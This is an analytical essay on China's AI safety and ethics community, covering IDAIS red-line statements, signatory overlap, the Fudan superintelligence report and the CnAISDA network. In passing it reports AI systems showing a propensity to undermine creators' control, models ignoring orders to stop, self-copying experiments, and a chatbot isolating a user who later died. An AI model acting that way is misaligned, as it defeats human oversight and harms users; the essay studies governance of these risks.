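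The IDAIS statements are more demanding, and they mostly build on one another. In the Oxford statement, scientists asked governments to require registration and outside audits, according to AGORA's summary of the statement by IDAIS (2023). In Beijing, the scientists proposed prohibiting systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a notice from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, names BAAI as the meeting's partner. The next day the participants met senior Chinese officials who, according to the organisers, were enthusiastic about the proposal.

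The IDAIS meeting in Venice addressed how to enforce the red lines. Under the statement adopted there, developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body could set common standards and commit to methods for checking that countries apply them. States might also make access to their markets conditional on compliance. This division of labour is sensible, since no government is likely to let foreigners inspect its best AI companies freely. But it works only if the checking methods exist, and the scientists asked for more money to develop them.

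By July 2025, AI systems seemed close to crossing one of the red lines set in Beijing. The signatories in Shanghai wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for safety tests before and after release, and for systems designed to be safe from the start rather than fixed later.

The superintelligence statement goes further than any of these. It calls for a halt, while the IDAIS texts would let companies keep building powerful AI under strict conditions. The subject can still be discussed publicly in China. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts from an interview in which a *People's Daily* commentator asked Zeng why safety should come first. The article introduced the statement as a call for a "temporary" prohibition, and the newspaper added that the views were not necessarily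 its own.

The London statement shifted the focus from machines that escape control to people who misuse them. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that within a year, groups with very few resources will gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had before. It calls for governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model that exceeded a threshold would face tests and possibly a delayed release, under a legal agreement, not just a voluntary promise.

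For biology, the scientists single out filtering training data. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. If developers remove the most dangerous material before training, the model has less dangerous knowledge to give out. The signatories say filtering can slow the spread of such knowledge but is not a lasting solution. They mention loss of control only near the end, where they say the cyberattacks should be a warning about it and other risks.

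The official Chinese translation of the London statement differs slightly from the English. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a slip, but it is a reason to treat a signature as better evidence that someone accepts a joint statement's main demand than that they endorse any single phrase in it.

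### Counting the Chinese signatories

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* has complete signature lists for the first four meetings. The count below includes people who work in China, whatever their nationality. A "returning" signatory had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement.

| Meeting | All signatories | Working in China | Returning | With a documented ethics post |
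|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 19 | 4 | None possible | 1: Zeng |
| Beijing 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 | 3: Zeng, Xue, Huang |
| Venice 2024 | 31 | 11* | 7* | 2: Zeng, Xue |
| Shanghai 2025 | 32 | 15 | 7 | 2: Xue, Gao Qiqi |

*One more if Zhang Ya-Qin signed in Venice.

Several cases are doubtful:

- The Venice signature list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, marks him as a signatory, and IDAIS names him among the scientists who met there.
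- Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed in Oxford, Venice and Shanghai. Yang-Hui He of the London Institute signed in Oxford, and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum signed in Venice and Shanghai. The count leaves them out because their listed employers or universities are outside China.
- Xue, Huang and Gao Qiqi count because of the national AI governance committee. Anyone who thinks its mandate too broad to be an ethics post should keep only Zeng.
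- London is missing because Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese participants, which is too little for a count.

Twenty-five people signed the joint statements from the four meetings, 11 of them more than once, for a total of 43 signatures. Yao signed all four. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Zhang HongJiang and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, each signed three. These six people account for 19 of the 43 signatures.

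Only four of the 25 Chinese signatories have a documented ethics post, and all four were listed in June 2019 as members of the same seven-person committee. A fifth member, Zhou Bowen, attended the Shanghai meeting as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but his name is not among the signatures. More than half of the committee therefore later took part in IDAIS. Other signatories may hold ethics posts that are not on record, because universities and companies rarely publicise who sits on their internal ethics committees.

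### How people come to sign

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first IDAIS meeting at a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18–20 October 2023, and the statement came out on 31 October. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, and *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes the two teams as still in close contact.

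IDAIS's accounts of its meetings mention no open call for participants. The founders, the forum and the local hosts presumably decide whom to invite, starting with people they know. On the day of the Oxford statement, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which gives organisers advice based on research into track II diplomacy (unofficial talks between people who have influence with governments but do not speak for them). There is good reason to invite the same people again, because such talks depend on trust, which strangers need more than one weekend to build. A repeated name may therefore mean only that the organisers wanted continuity.

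Of the four Chinese signatories in Oxford, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were from Tsinghua, and Zhang HongJiang and Zeng had ties to BAAI. Zhang HongJiang was BAAI's founding chairman, and Zeng had founded an ethics centre there. BAAI then helped to host the Beijing meeting. Its chairman, Huang, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed there, as did the head of the AI company Zhipu. The four new Chinese signatories in Venice were Zhipu's chief scientist, a researcher from an institute that Yao leads, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

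That laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were partners for the next meeting, in Shanghai. Eight of the 15 Chinese signatories there were new. Two of the eight worked for the hosts, and three worked for other institutions in the city: Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong of Fudan University, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the company StepFun.

Some invitations had reasons beyond personal connections. Gao had already co-written the *Science* paper. Pan had led experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves, one of the abilities that the Beijing statement called for prohibiting, so organisers had an obvious reason to invite him. Expertise and connections are often impossible to separate, because the leading Chinese researchers on these questions work at a handful of institutions and know one another.

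Concordia AI also brings many of the same people together. Ng, who works there, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, but IDAIS does not list Concordia as a host of any meeting from Beijing to London. The company runs its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as China's flagship AI event. The forum's guests in 2026 included Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

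Concordia also supplies much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese opinion. It publishes a newsletter and a yearly report on AI safety in China, and it collects Chinese experts' statements about the risks. MIRI's selection of Chinese warnings takes Zeng's remark about humans and ants from that collection. Concordia also links Chinese and foreign researchers who would otherwise have little contact. Its work is useful, but foreigners who cite the same Chinese expert in different reports may all have found the name through Concordia.

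The same people turn up well beyond IDAIS:

- Yao, Zeng and Tse signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* and the life sciences.
- Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Tse and Zhipu's Tang Jie, who appear in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*.
- Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhou and Tse are on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
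- Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs.

Bengio founded IDAIS with both advisers, Yao and Zhang, and was lead author of the *Science* paper they joined. He had excellent reasons to ask them, as Yao had won the Turing Award and Zhang had once run a large part of China's AI industry. But each appointment also made them better known to the people who would fill the next one. Scientists could sign the extinction statement and the call to halt superintelligence without attending a meeting, so those two signatures depended less on an invitation. The IDAIS statements came out of meetings of a few dozen guests, and other researchers in China may share Yao's fears without having attended.

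## Chinese ethicists and safety researchers with only one of the two roles

Most of the scholars discussed so far are famous, and famous scholars are often asked to do both ethics and safety work. If China has separate ethics and safety camps, they should be easier to see among less famous philosophers who aren't asked to sign warnings about extinction and less famous engineers who aren't asked to write ethical norms.

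Two reports name many such people. A committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a report on AI safety and governance in November 2025. Philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report on superintelligence in July 2026. The ethicists Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Liu Yongmou of Renmin University contributed to both. The technical researchers Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed only to the World Internet Conference report.

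Zhou Bowen and Yang Qingfeng don't quite fit on this list, though both seem to belong. Zhou, a safety researcher who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also has an ethics post because he was among the first members of the national AI governance committee in 2019. Yang is a philosopher, but the Fudan report he led makes it hard to classify him as only an ethicist.

### How the Fudan philosophers divide AI ethics

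*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the English edition of the Fudan report, and "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The report divides AI ethics into a technology-oriented branch and a humanistic branch, and finds seven approaches in use.

| Branch | Approach | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-oriented | Scenarios | The field of use, such as medicine, driving or credit |
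| Technology-oriented | Technical challenges | Known faults: opacity, bias, responsibility that nobody can trace |
| Technology-oriented | Capabilities | How able and autonomous the system is |
| Technology-oriented | Life cycle | Each stage from design to monitoring after release |
| Humanistic | Interpretation | What a principle such as fairness means in people's lives |
| Humanistic | Critique | Who holds power over AI and who pays for it |
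| Humanistic | Human-machine relations | How people act when they work with AI |

Bias and privacy appear under several of these headings, and extreme risk appears under capabilities. A narrow system that reads medical images raises problems of bias, privacy and overreliance. A system with roughly human-level general intelligence adds the problem of goals that differ from what its makers wanted. With superintelligence, the question becomes "whether humanity can retain overall control and value leadership".

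The Fudan philosophers treat losing control of AI as an ethical problem. They define AI ethics as the principles and values that guide the governance of AI safety and risk, which makes safety part of their subject. They also count "AI safety as a global public good", the title of the 2024 report whose drafting Xue Lan led, as one of the new concepts in the ethics of technology.

The critical approach is the closest to what Timnit Gebru and her co-authors told the signatories of the pause letter. Its questions are who decides which problems AI should solve, who controls the data and computing power, and who is harmed by automation. In the English-language dispute, critics used these questions to answer people who worried about superintelligence. Yang and his colleagues raise them a few pages after discussing superintelligence, and see no conflict between the two concerns.

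Their best example linking the two subjects is a self-driving car whose driver must be ready to take over at any moment. The more reliable the car becomes, the less attentive the driver is, so the driver remains responsible but can no longer exercise that responsibility. This is both what ethicists would call a question of blame and what safety researchers would call a failure of human oversight. The same thing could happen to an engineer who supervises a powerful AI agent that has behaved well for months.

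### What "existential" means at Fudan

The report calls the risk from superintelligence "existential". English-speaking safety researchers use that word for human extinction or something about as bad, but Yang and his colleagues mostly use it for a change in how human beings exist: in their forms of life, relationships and idea of themselves.

Yang and his colleagues take the theory from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argues that people always live inside shared spaces that shape them. He calls close relationships, such as that of a mother and child, "bubbles", nations and religions "globes", and modern society "foam", in which people are packed together yet isolated. Yang and his colleagues say that AI creates new spaces of this kind, and that the danger, which they call "spherical risk", comes from strain inside the space.

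Their main case concerns a 36-year-old American man who formed an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father has sued Google. The report states as fact that the chatbot cut him off from other people and persuaded him that the two of them could be together in a digital world. It describes a distorted bubble between a person with emotional needs and a chatbot with no consciousness or moral responsibility.

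This case is serious, but it involves a product that was already on sale. American ethicists would class it as a present harm, and it does not depend on superintelligence. A reader who counted every use of "existential" in the report as a warning of extinction would badly misread it. The passage on whether humanity can keep overall control is much better evidence because the danger is explicit there.

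That passage also makes it hard to describe Yang Qingfeng as only an ethicist. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), he is a research fellow at Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future and led the report's writing team of 12. His post has an ethics mandate, and the report treats the loss of human control over superintelligence as an ethical risk. He narrowly passes the strict test, because the report discusses whether humans can stay in control but does not estimate how likely they are to fail.

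Yang passes only narrowly and is only one philosopher, but his case matters because it is at least some evidence that the combination exists outside a single committee. The four IDAIS signatories with documented ethics posts all belonged to the same seven-person committee in 2019. Yang did not, and he came to the subject of superintelligence through the philosophy of technology.

### A complaint from the opposite direction

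Gebru and her co-authors complained that talk of runaway AI drew attention away from real harms. In the Fudan report, Yang and his colleagues instead complain that most ethics and safety work has not taken superintelligence seriously enough. They say most ethical frameworks deal with familiar problems such as bias, opacity, privacy, misuse and even loss of control, and pay too little attention to what is new about superintelligence.

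They cite the pause letter, the 2025 statement on superintelligence and the call for red lines as signs of proper concern. They also cite Zhou Bowen and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for the view that AGI is close. (Zhou's remark is a forecast, not a warning, so it does not give him a dual role.) These citations suggest that they do not consider extreme risk a distraction. Other Chinese scholars may well consider it one, but they would be more likely to say so in a philosophy journal than in a report launched at the country's biggest AI conference.

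Yang and his colleagues criticise safety researchers' methods. Safety researchers usually identify a danger, measure how likely and how severe it is, and then set rules to contain it. Yang and his colleagues give the example of Concordia AI's risk management framework, which sorts dangers into misuse, loss of control, unintended harm and systemic effects, and sets a "yellow line" and a "red line" for each level of concern. The Fudan group accepts that this approach works for ordinary AI but thinks it "ceases to function" for AGI and superintelligence.

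They give three reasons:

- The risk builds up through months of contact between people and machines, so it has no clear edges.
- Nobody can estimate the probability of behaviour that has never occurred.
- AI changes the people who use it, including what they want.

The third reason is a good one, because regulators often ask users whether a product is harmful, and a user whom a chatbot has gradually cut off from friends may sincerely report being happier than ever. Zeng Yi's co-alignment plan has the same problem.

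The second reason does not fully support the report's conclusion, because a red line need not depend on a probability. If the rule is that no system may copy itself without permission, a laboratory can test whether a system is able to, and stop if it is, without knowing the odds that the system would ever do so in the wild. Such rules have other problems, but being unable to calculate the probability is as much a reason to adopt them as to reject them.

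The report also cites the European Union, which has had to delay its rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards are not ready. The delay shows that standards take a long time to write, not that sorting AI systems by risk is the wrong idea.

In a table on ethics and innovation, Yang and his colleagues disagree with safety research in a stranger way, by ranking value alignment as less serious than justice and the digital divide (the gap between people with and without good access to technology). They say the ultimate purpose of setting an ethical agenda is "to build a country strong in science and technology", and they sort ethical issues by whether they hold innovation back. They put justice and the digital divide in the most serious class because engineers cannot solve them and mishandling them could cause a social crisis. Value alignment is in a milder class with privacy, for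 problems that engineers can deal with and that are "unlikely to cause social crises" even if something goes wrong.

Most safety researchers would find this very surprising. If an AI system far more capable than people had the wrong values, the outcome would probably be worse than a social crisis. The table may cover only present-day chatbots, and its labels are confusing because it also calls the serious class "alignment-oriented". Still, it suggests that philosophers can take superintelligence very seriously but disagree with engineers about which part of the problem is hard.

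### A contract with a superintelligence

The Fudan group's proposed remedy is also recognisably the work of philosophers. Yang and his colleagues propose an "Ethicist AI" that would manage a contract between humans and machines, whereas Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

They begin with Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who held that people escape a war of all against all by giving up some of their freedom. Yang and his colleagues call an agreement made out of such necessity a negative contract. Its weakness is that a party may walk out once it becomes strong enough. They want a positive contract, which both sides would join for the sake of a shared life. It would work roughly like this:

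1. Software watches for "ethical frictions", cases in which what the AI is doing conflicts with the agreed values.
2. When it finds one, the system suspends the disputed action.
3. It records the conflict in a four-valued logic. Such logics usually allow "both" and "neither" as well as "true" and "false", so the machine can register that two rules contradict each other without having to pick one.
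4. A committee of people from different groups discusses the case and decides.

This seems a sensible design for hospitals or lenders. Many systems do harm because they must give an answer when the right response is to stop and ask someone. It would also give ethicists something to do besides publishing principles, which the report rightly says have no force of their own.

With a superintelligence, everything depends on the second step, in which the system stops when the contract requires it. When Zeng's group tested whether current models would obey an order to stop, several ignored it every time. Hobbes partly explained why people keep such a bargain by arguing that they are roughly equal and even the weakest can kill the strongest, but a superintelligence would by definition not be our equal. The word "positive" describes how we would like the stronger party to feel about the contract.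 Making it feel that way is the alignment problem, which is left to engineers in the report's table.

### Different people at the same conference

The Fudan philosophers study the same subject as safety researchers but, judging by the names on the report, seem to work with them little. The nine expert advisers come from philosophy, law, standards and media studies. Two scientific advisers come from Fudan's school of data science and Manchester's engineering school. None of the eleven is listed under an institute for frontier AI safety.

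Pan Xudong and Gao Qiqi, who both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, work at Fudan itself and could have filled the gap, but the report names neither as a writer or adviser. They may have talked with its writers regularly and informally, but their absence is what one would expect if philosophers and safety researchers mostly worked apart.

The report's launch also suggests a split between ethics and safety work. Yang and his colleagues presented it on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a forum on global governance and sustainable development that included Sloterdijk. Two days later, the conference held a separate forum on the safety of frontier AI and AI agents. According to Yicai, more than 20 experts discussed how to monitor frontier risks and what to do in an emergency if an agent escapes control, and the forum released five products, including technical tools,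 grading standards and emergency plans. Yicai does not name the experts, so some may have attended both forums.

Some of the advisers also seem to have come to superintelligence through their existing fields. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, says in a note to the report that a pressing issue is who should pay when several AI agents cause damage together. This legal question is similar to Zhang Linghan's about agents that exceed their authority.

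### The World Internet Conference's AI committee

Some of these philosophers have at least a formal connection to technical researchers through the World Internet Conference's Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The organisation set up the committee in Wuzhen on 20 November 2024. According to China Daily, it began with over 170 members and three areas of work: cooperation on standards, AI safety and governance, and the development of industry.

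Most of the committee's leaders come from computing and business. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, is chief chair. The other founding chairs were Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhou Hongyi (founder of the security company 360), and two computer scientists from Southampton and Vienna. In November 2026, Guangming Online introduced Zeng as a professor at Renmin University. A year after its founding, the committee added vice-chairs from companies including 360 and Ant Group (China Daily, 2025).

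A seat on this committee is poor evidence of either role, because its mandate covers industry as well as safety, and someone could join to promote a company's products. Wang leads the committee, which has a safety programme, but his UN biography mentions neither an ethics post nor a warning about catastrophe.

Zeng leads the committee's safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher. Its first report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, came out on 8 November 2025, according to China Daily (2025).

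In the report, Zeng, Wang and colleagues treat ethics and safety as one subject for governments. They say that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, and that more than 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. They conclude from this that "AI safety and ethical issues" are becoming global challenges. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase must come from journalists writing more about AI. The report lists UNESCO's ethics recommendation and UNICEF's guidance on children among global efforts to build an AI safety framework. It also has a part on major global risks.

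### Writing together and being listed together

The mix of names at the front of the report looks like evidence against separate camps of ethicists and safety researchers. Besides the two leaders, the report lists 61 "experts and contributors", including Duan Weiwen, Liu Yongmou, Yang Yaodong, Qiao Yu, Zhang Linghan and Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI in Germany. The list also includes staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Lenovo, the AI company MiniMax and several telecoms firms.

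According to the heading above the names, the list includes members and invited experts of the programme, as well as people who "provided contents or comments to the report". Someone who drafted ten pages on alignment would be listed in the same way as someone who asked for a change to a footnote, and a programme member who did neither might be listed too.

The report has a separate writing group of 14 people. Five are from Zeng's institutes, including Zeng himself, seven are from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two are from the World Internet Conference. Zeng, one of the two leaders, is the only member of the writing group who is also on the other list, so Duan, Liu, Yang Yaodong and Qiao do not seem to have written the report.

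The writing group includes Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, who compared AI ethics codes with Zeng in 2018. The report therefore probably connects ethics and safety the way Zeng does, and it is not evidence that 61 other people reached that view independently.

| Scholar | Institution | Fudan report, 2026 | World Internet Conference report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Qingfeng | Fudan University | Led the writing | Not listed |
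| Duan Weiwen | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Adviser | Expert or contributor |
| Liu Yongmou | Renmin University | Adviser | Expert or contributor |
| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Not listed | Expert or contributor |
| Qiao Yu | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not listed | Expert or contributor |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cited on AGI | Not listed |

Duan and Liu are the only two of Fudan's nine expert advisers who also had a part in the World Internet Conference report. They might be brokers, people who carry ideas between two groups that otherwise have little contact, but they could have been listed in both reports just for commenting on drafts. Neither listing shows that Duan or Liu personally fears losing control of AI, since advisers don't usually answer for every claim in a report.

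The evidence that Yang Yaodong and Qiao are only safety researchers is equally weak. The list gives their employers but not their views on fairness or dignity, and either could hold an unrecorded ethics post. All four may hold only one role, but these two documents are not enough to establish that.

Being listed together is some evidence that the two groups are not hostile to each other. If they despised each other, some people would refuse to appear under the same heading, and organisers would learn not to ask. Nobody seems to have objected here. But Chinese scholars have reasons to be agreeable in this setting whatever they think of one another. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, chaired the World Internet Conference when the committee was founded. A philosopher who thought alignment research was a waste of money would be unwise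 to say so for the first time in a report from the conference.

Such disagreements, if they exist, are more likely to come out in meetings. On 20 March 2026 the safety programme brought together more than 50 experts, in Beijing and online, to discuss the outline of a new report on the risks of frontier AI. People from UNESCO, the OECD, Peking University, Huawei and MiniMax took part. Zeng said the report would analyse where the world agrees and disagrees in its understanding of AI risk. The World Internet Conference reported that the participants exchanged ideas "in-depth" and all stressed the importance of identifying risks systematically. Official accounts of meetings read like this even when people have argued, so an outsider cannot tell whether these participants disagreed.

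The programme planned to release the new report at the Wuzhen summit in November 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) mentions a series of documents but describes only one, an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals, so the risk report may have come out with little notice or may be late. The report's chapter on disagreement could show whether Chinese ethicists and engineers differ over which risks matter most, though the drafters may cover only disagreements between countries.

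## How Chinese institutions choose their AI experts

Officials may keep appointing Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao to AI bodies simply because they already know and trust them. If so, the fact that the same people hold ethics posts and warn of catastrophe reflects officials' habits more than how Chinese researchers divide their field. This explanation assumes that officials do the choosing and that they choose from a short list. The history of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is much better evidence for the short list than for officials doing the choosing, because a few experts pressed for the institution that then gave them a platform.

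### Why ministries ask professors

Chinese ministries that want to write rules for AI need people who understand the technology and know what other governments are doing, and they usually ask academics. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas, and add that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities close to national goals. Officials can consult professors fairly safely because universities already answer to the Party and most professors have no product whose sales depend on the rules.

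Company executives have more to gain from the rules than professors do, and more to lose by criticising them in public, but they can still reach the leadership by other routes. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Two of the first seven members of the national AI governance committee also came from companies, so professors aren't the only formal advisers.

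Famous academics give a ministry's documents scientific authority, and sometimes they supply wording that higher officials adopt. In October 2023 Xi introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that this echoes the norms the national AI governance committee wrote two years earlier. Xi's drafters could have come up with such a general phrase themselves, but the order of events suggests that advisers' wording can reach higher officials.

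Advisers may not have much power, though. The committee belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which has had a smaller role in domestic AI regulation since a 2023 reorganisation, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The Cyberspace Administration now leads on binding rules, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government. Sheehan warns that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power in the Chinese system.

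Each appointment also makes the next more likely. Officials risk blame if a stranger they pick causes embarrassment, so earlier committee work reassures them. Foreign organisers want Chinese guests with influence at home and take official titles as a sign of it. Xue's career may have grown this way. He chaired the ministry's committee in 2019, joined the paper on extreme AI risks in 2023, began signing IDAIS statements in 2024 and helped to launch CnAISDA in 2025. When he joined a panel at the US Capitol in 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) introduced him to American readers as the chair of the national committee.

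A scholar who gets a title for work on either AI ethics or catastrophic risk may receive invitations to discuss the other subject because of that title. The scholar's career can then cover both subjects without anyone having to decide whether they belong together. The same record could also belong to a scholar who is very good at the job, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish because ministries rarely publish their reasons for choosing someone.

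### The rival bids of 2024

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted one too. They gained a good argument for it the following year, when the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create an institute.

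The idea of an institute came up publicly in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to it after comments by Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute. In July the Party's leaders called for oversight of AI *anquan*, which some people took as a sign that an institute would follow.

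Several groups then tried to become that institute. An AI safety body appeared in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's Beijing-AISI followed in September. People also put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he used a slide to present a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Meanwhile, Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were competing to control whatever emerged.

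They had not settled the matter by November, when the international network met in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, although DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina found it unclear whether China had been too slow or the organisers had wanted to keep it out.

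### A network with a Tsinghua telephone number

The government eventually avoided choosing a winner. CnAISDA made its public debut on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, as a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- BAAI and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both in Beijing;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
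- two bodies connected with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: CAICT, a think tank that tests AI models, and CCID, which works on industrial development.

CCID is the surprising member because it has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent industry among the many safety researchers.

The network's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the same phrase that Zeng had shown at the UN. The network became the national institute instead of Zeng's Beijing-AISI, which is not a member. However, Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, is a member, and the network's website features him as an expert.

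Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which lists an address and telephone number at the university. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads, hosted the launch. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article based on Singer and colleagues' paper, names seven of CnAISDA's leaders. Four of them, Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Xu Wei, work at Tsinghua. Three, Xue, Zeng and Zhou Bowen, were on the ministry's seven-person committee in 2019. The overlap among all the leaders may be smaller, since the article picks out the best-known people and DigiChina counted ten experts on the website. Even so, the overlap is large for a country with thousands of AI researchers.

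These experts took much of the initiative themselves, rather than simply being chosen by the state. They had argued for an institute, made rival proposals for one and hosted its launch. Singer and colleagues call them "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until a government adopts it. Officials supported the result, and they may have vetoed candidates unknown to outsiders.

The network's tie to the government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed this. Sheehan and others heard that it sits under the NDRC without formally belonging to the government. This ambiguity is probably convenient, because the network can speak for China at a conference without committing any ministry to what it says.

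### What CnAISDA has done

CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for any AI system that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival, action against disinformation, and help for developing countries. The organization's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. A simpler explanation could be that the foreign bodies CnAISDA hoped to join already had "safety" in their names.

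So far the network has mostly organised events. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it reissued a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, adding slightly more on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was absent from the second. The network also held panels on technical verification and the risks of AI agents. According to AI Frontiers, the network still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website that autumn.

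China sent a smaller delegation to the next global summit, in Delhi in early 2026, than it had to Paris, and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

In July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, some from the British, American and Indian delegations to the conference. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account from Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, Yao named three main risks of frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long periods and "cognitive erosion". The last sounds much like the loss of human agency that Zeng's group tests for. Yao's colleagues presented tests of AI safety, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how well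 an organisation manages AI safety.

Unlike the British institute, CnAISDA does not seem to test models itself, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Being one of CnAISDA's experts is therefore good evidence that someone is acceptable as a Chinese voice abroad, but weaker evidence that they have power within China.

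### Fu Ying and Gong Ke

Fu Ying is a diplomat, not a scientist. She was a vice minister in China's foreign ministry, a rank few women there have surpassed. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not mention her at launch.

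She meets the strict test for concern with catastrophic risk because she signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she also called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter aisafetychina. She does not meet the strict test for ethics, which requires a post on a body with an ethics mandate, because her centre's mandate is security. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable, but drafting principles does not meet that requirement.

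Fu's newspaper article on the launch of CnAISDA shows how hard it can be to separate a personal view from a national interest. In it she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing the most powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that anyone can misuse an open model but argued that outsiders can also find its faults more easily. Many computer scientists outside China would agree with her. The argument also serves China's interests, since Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models.

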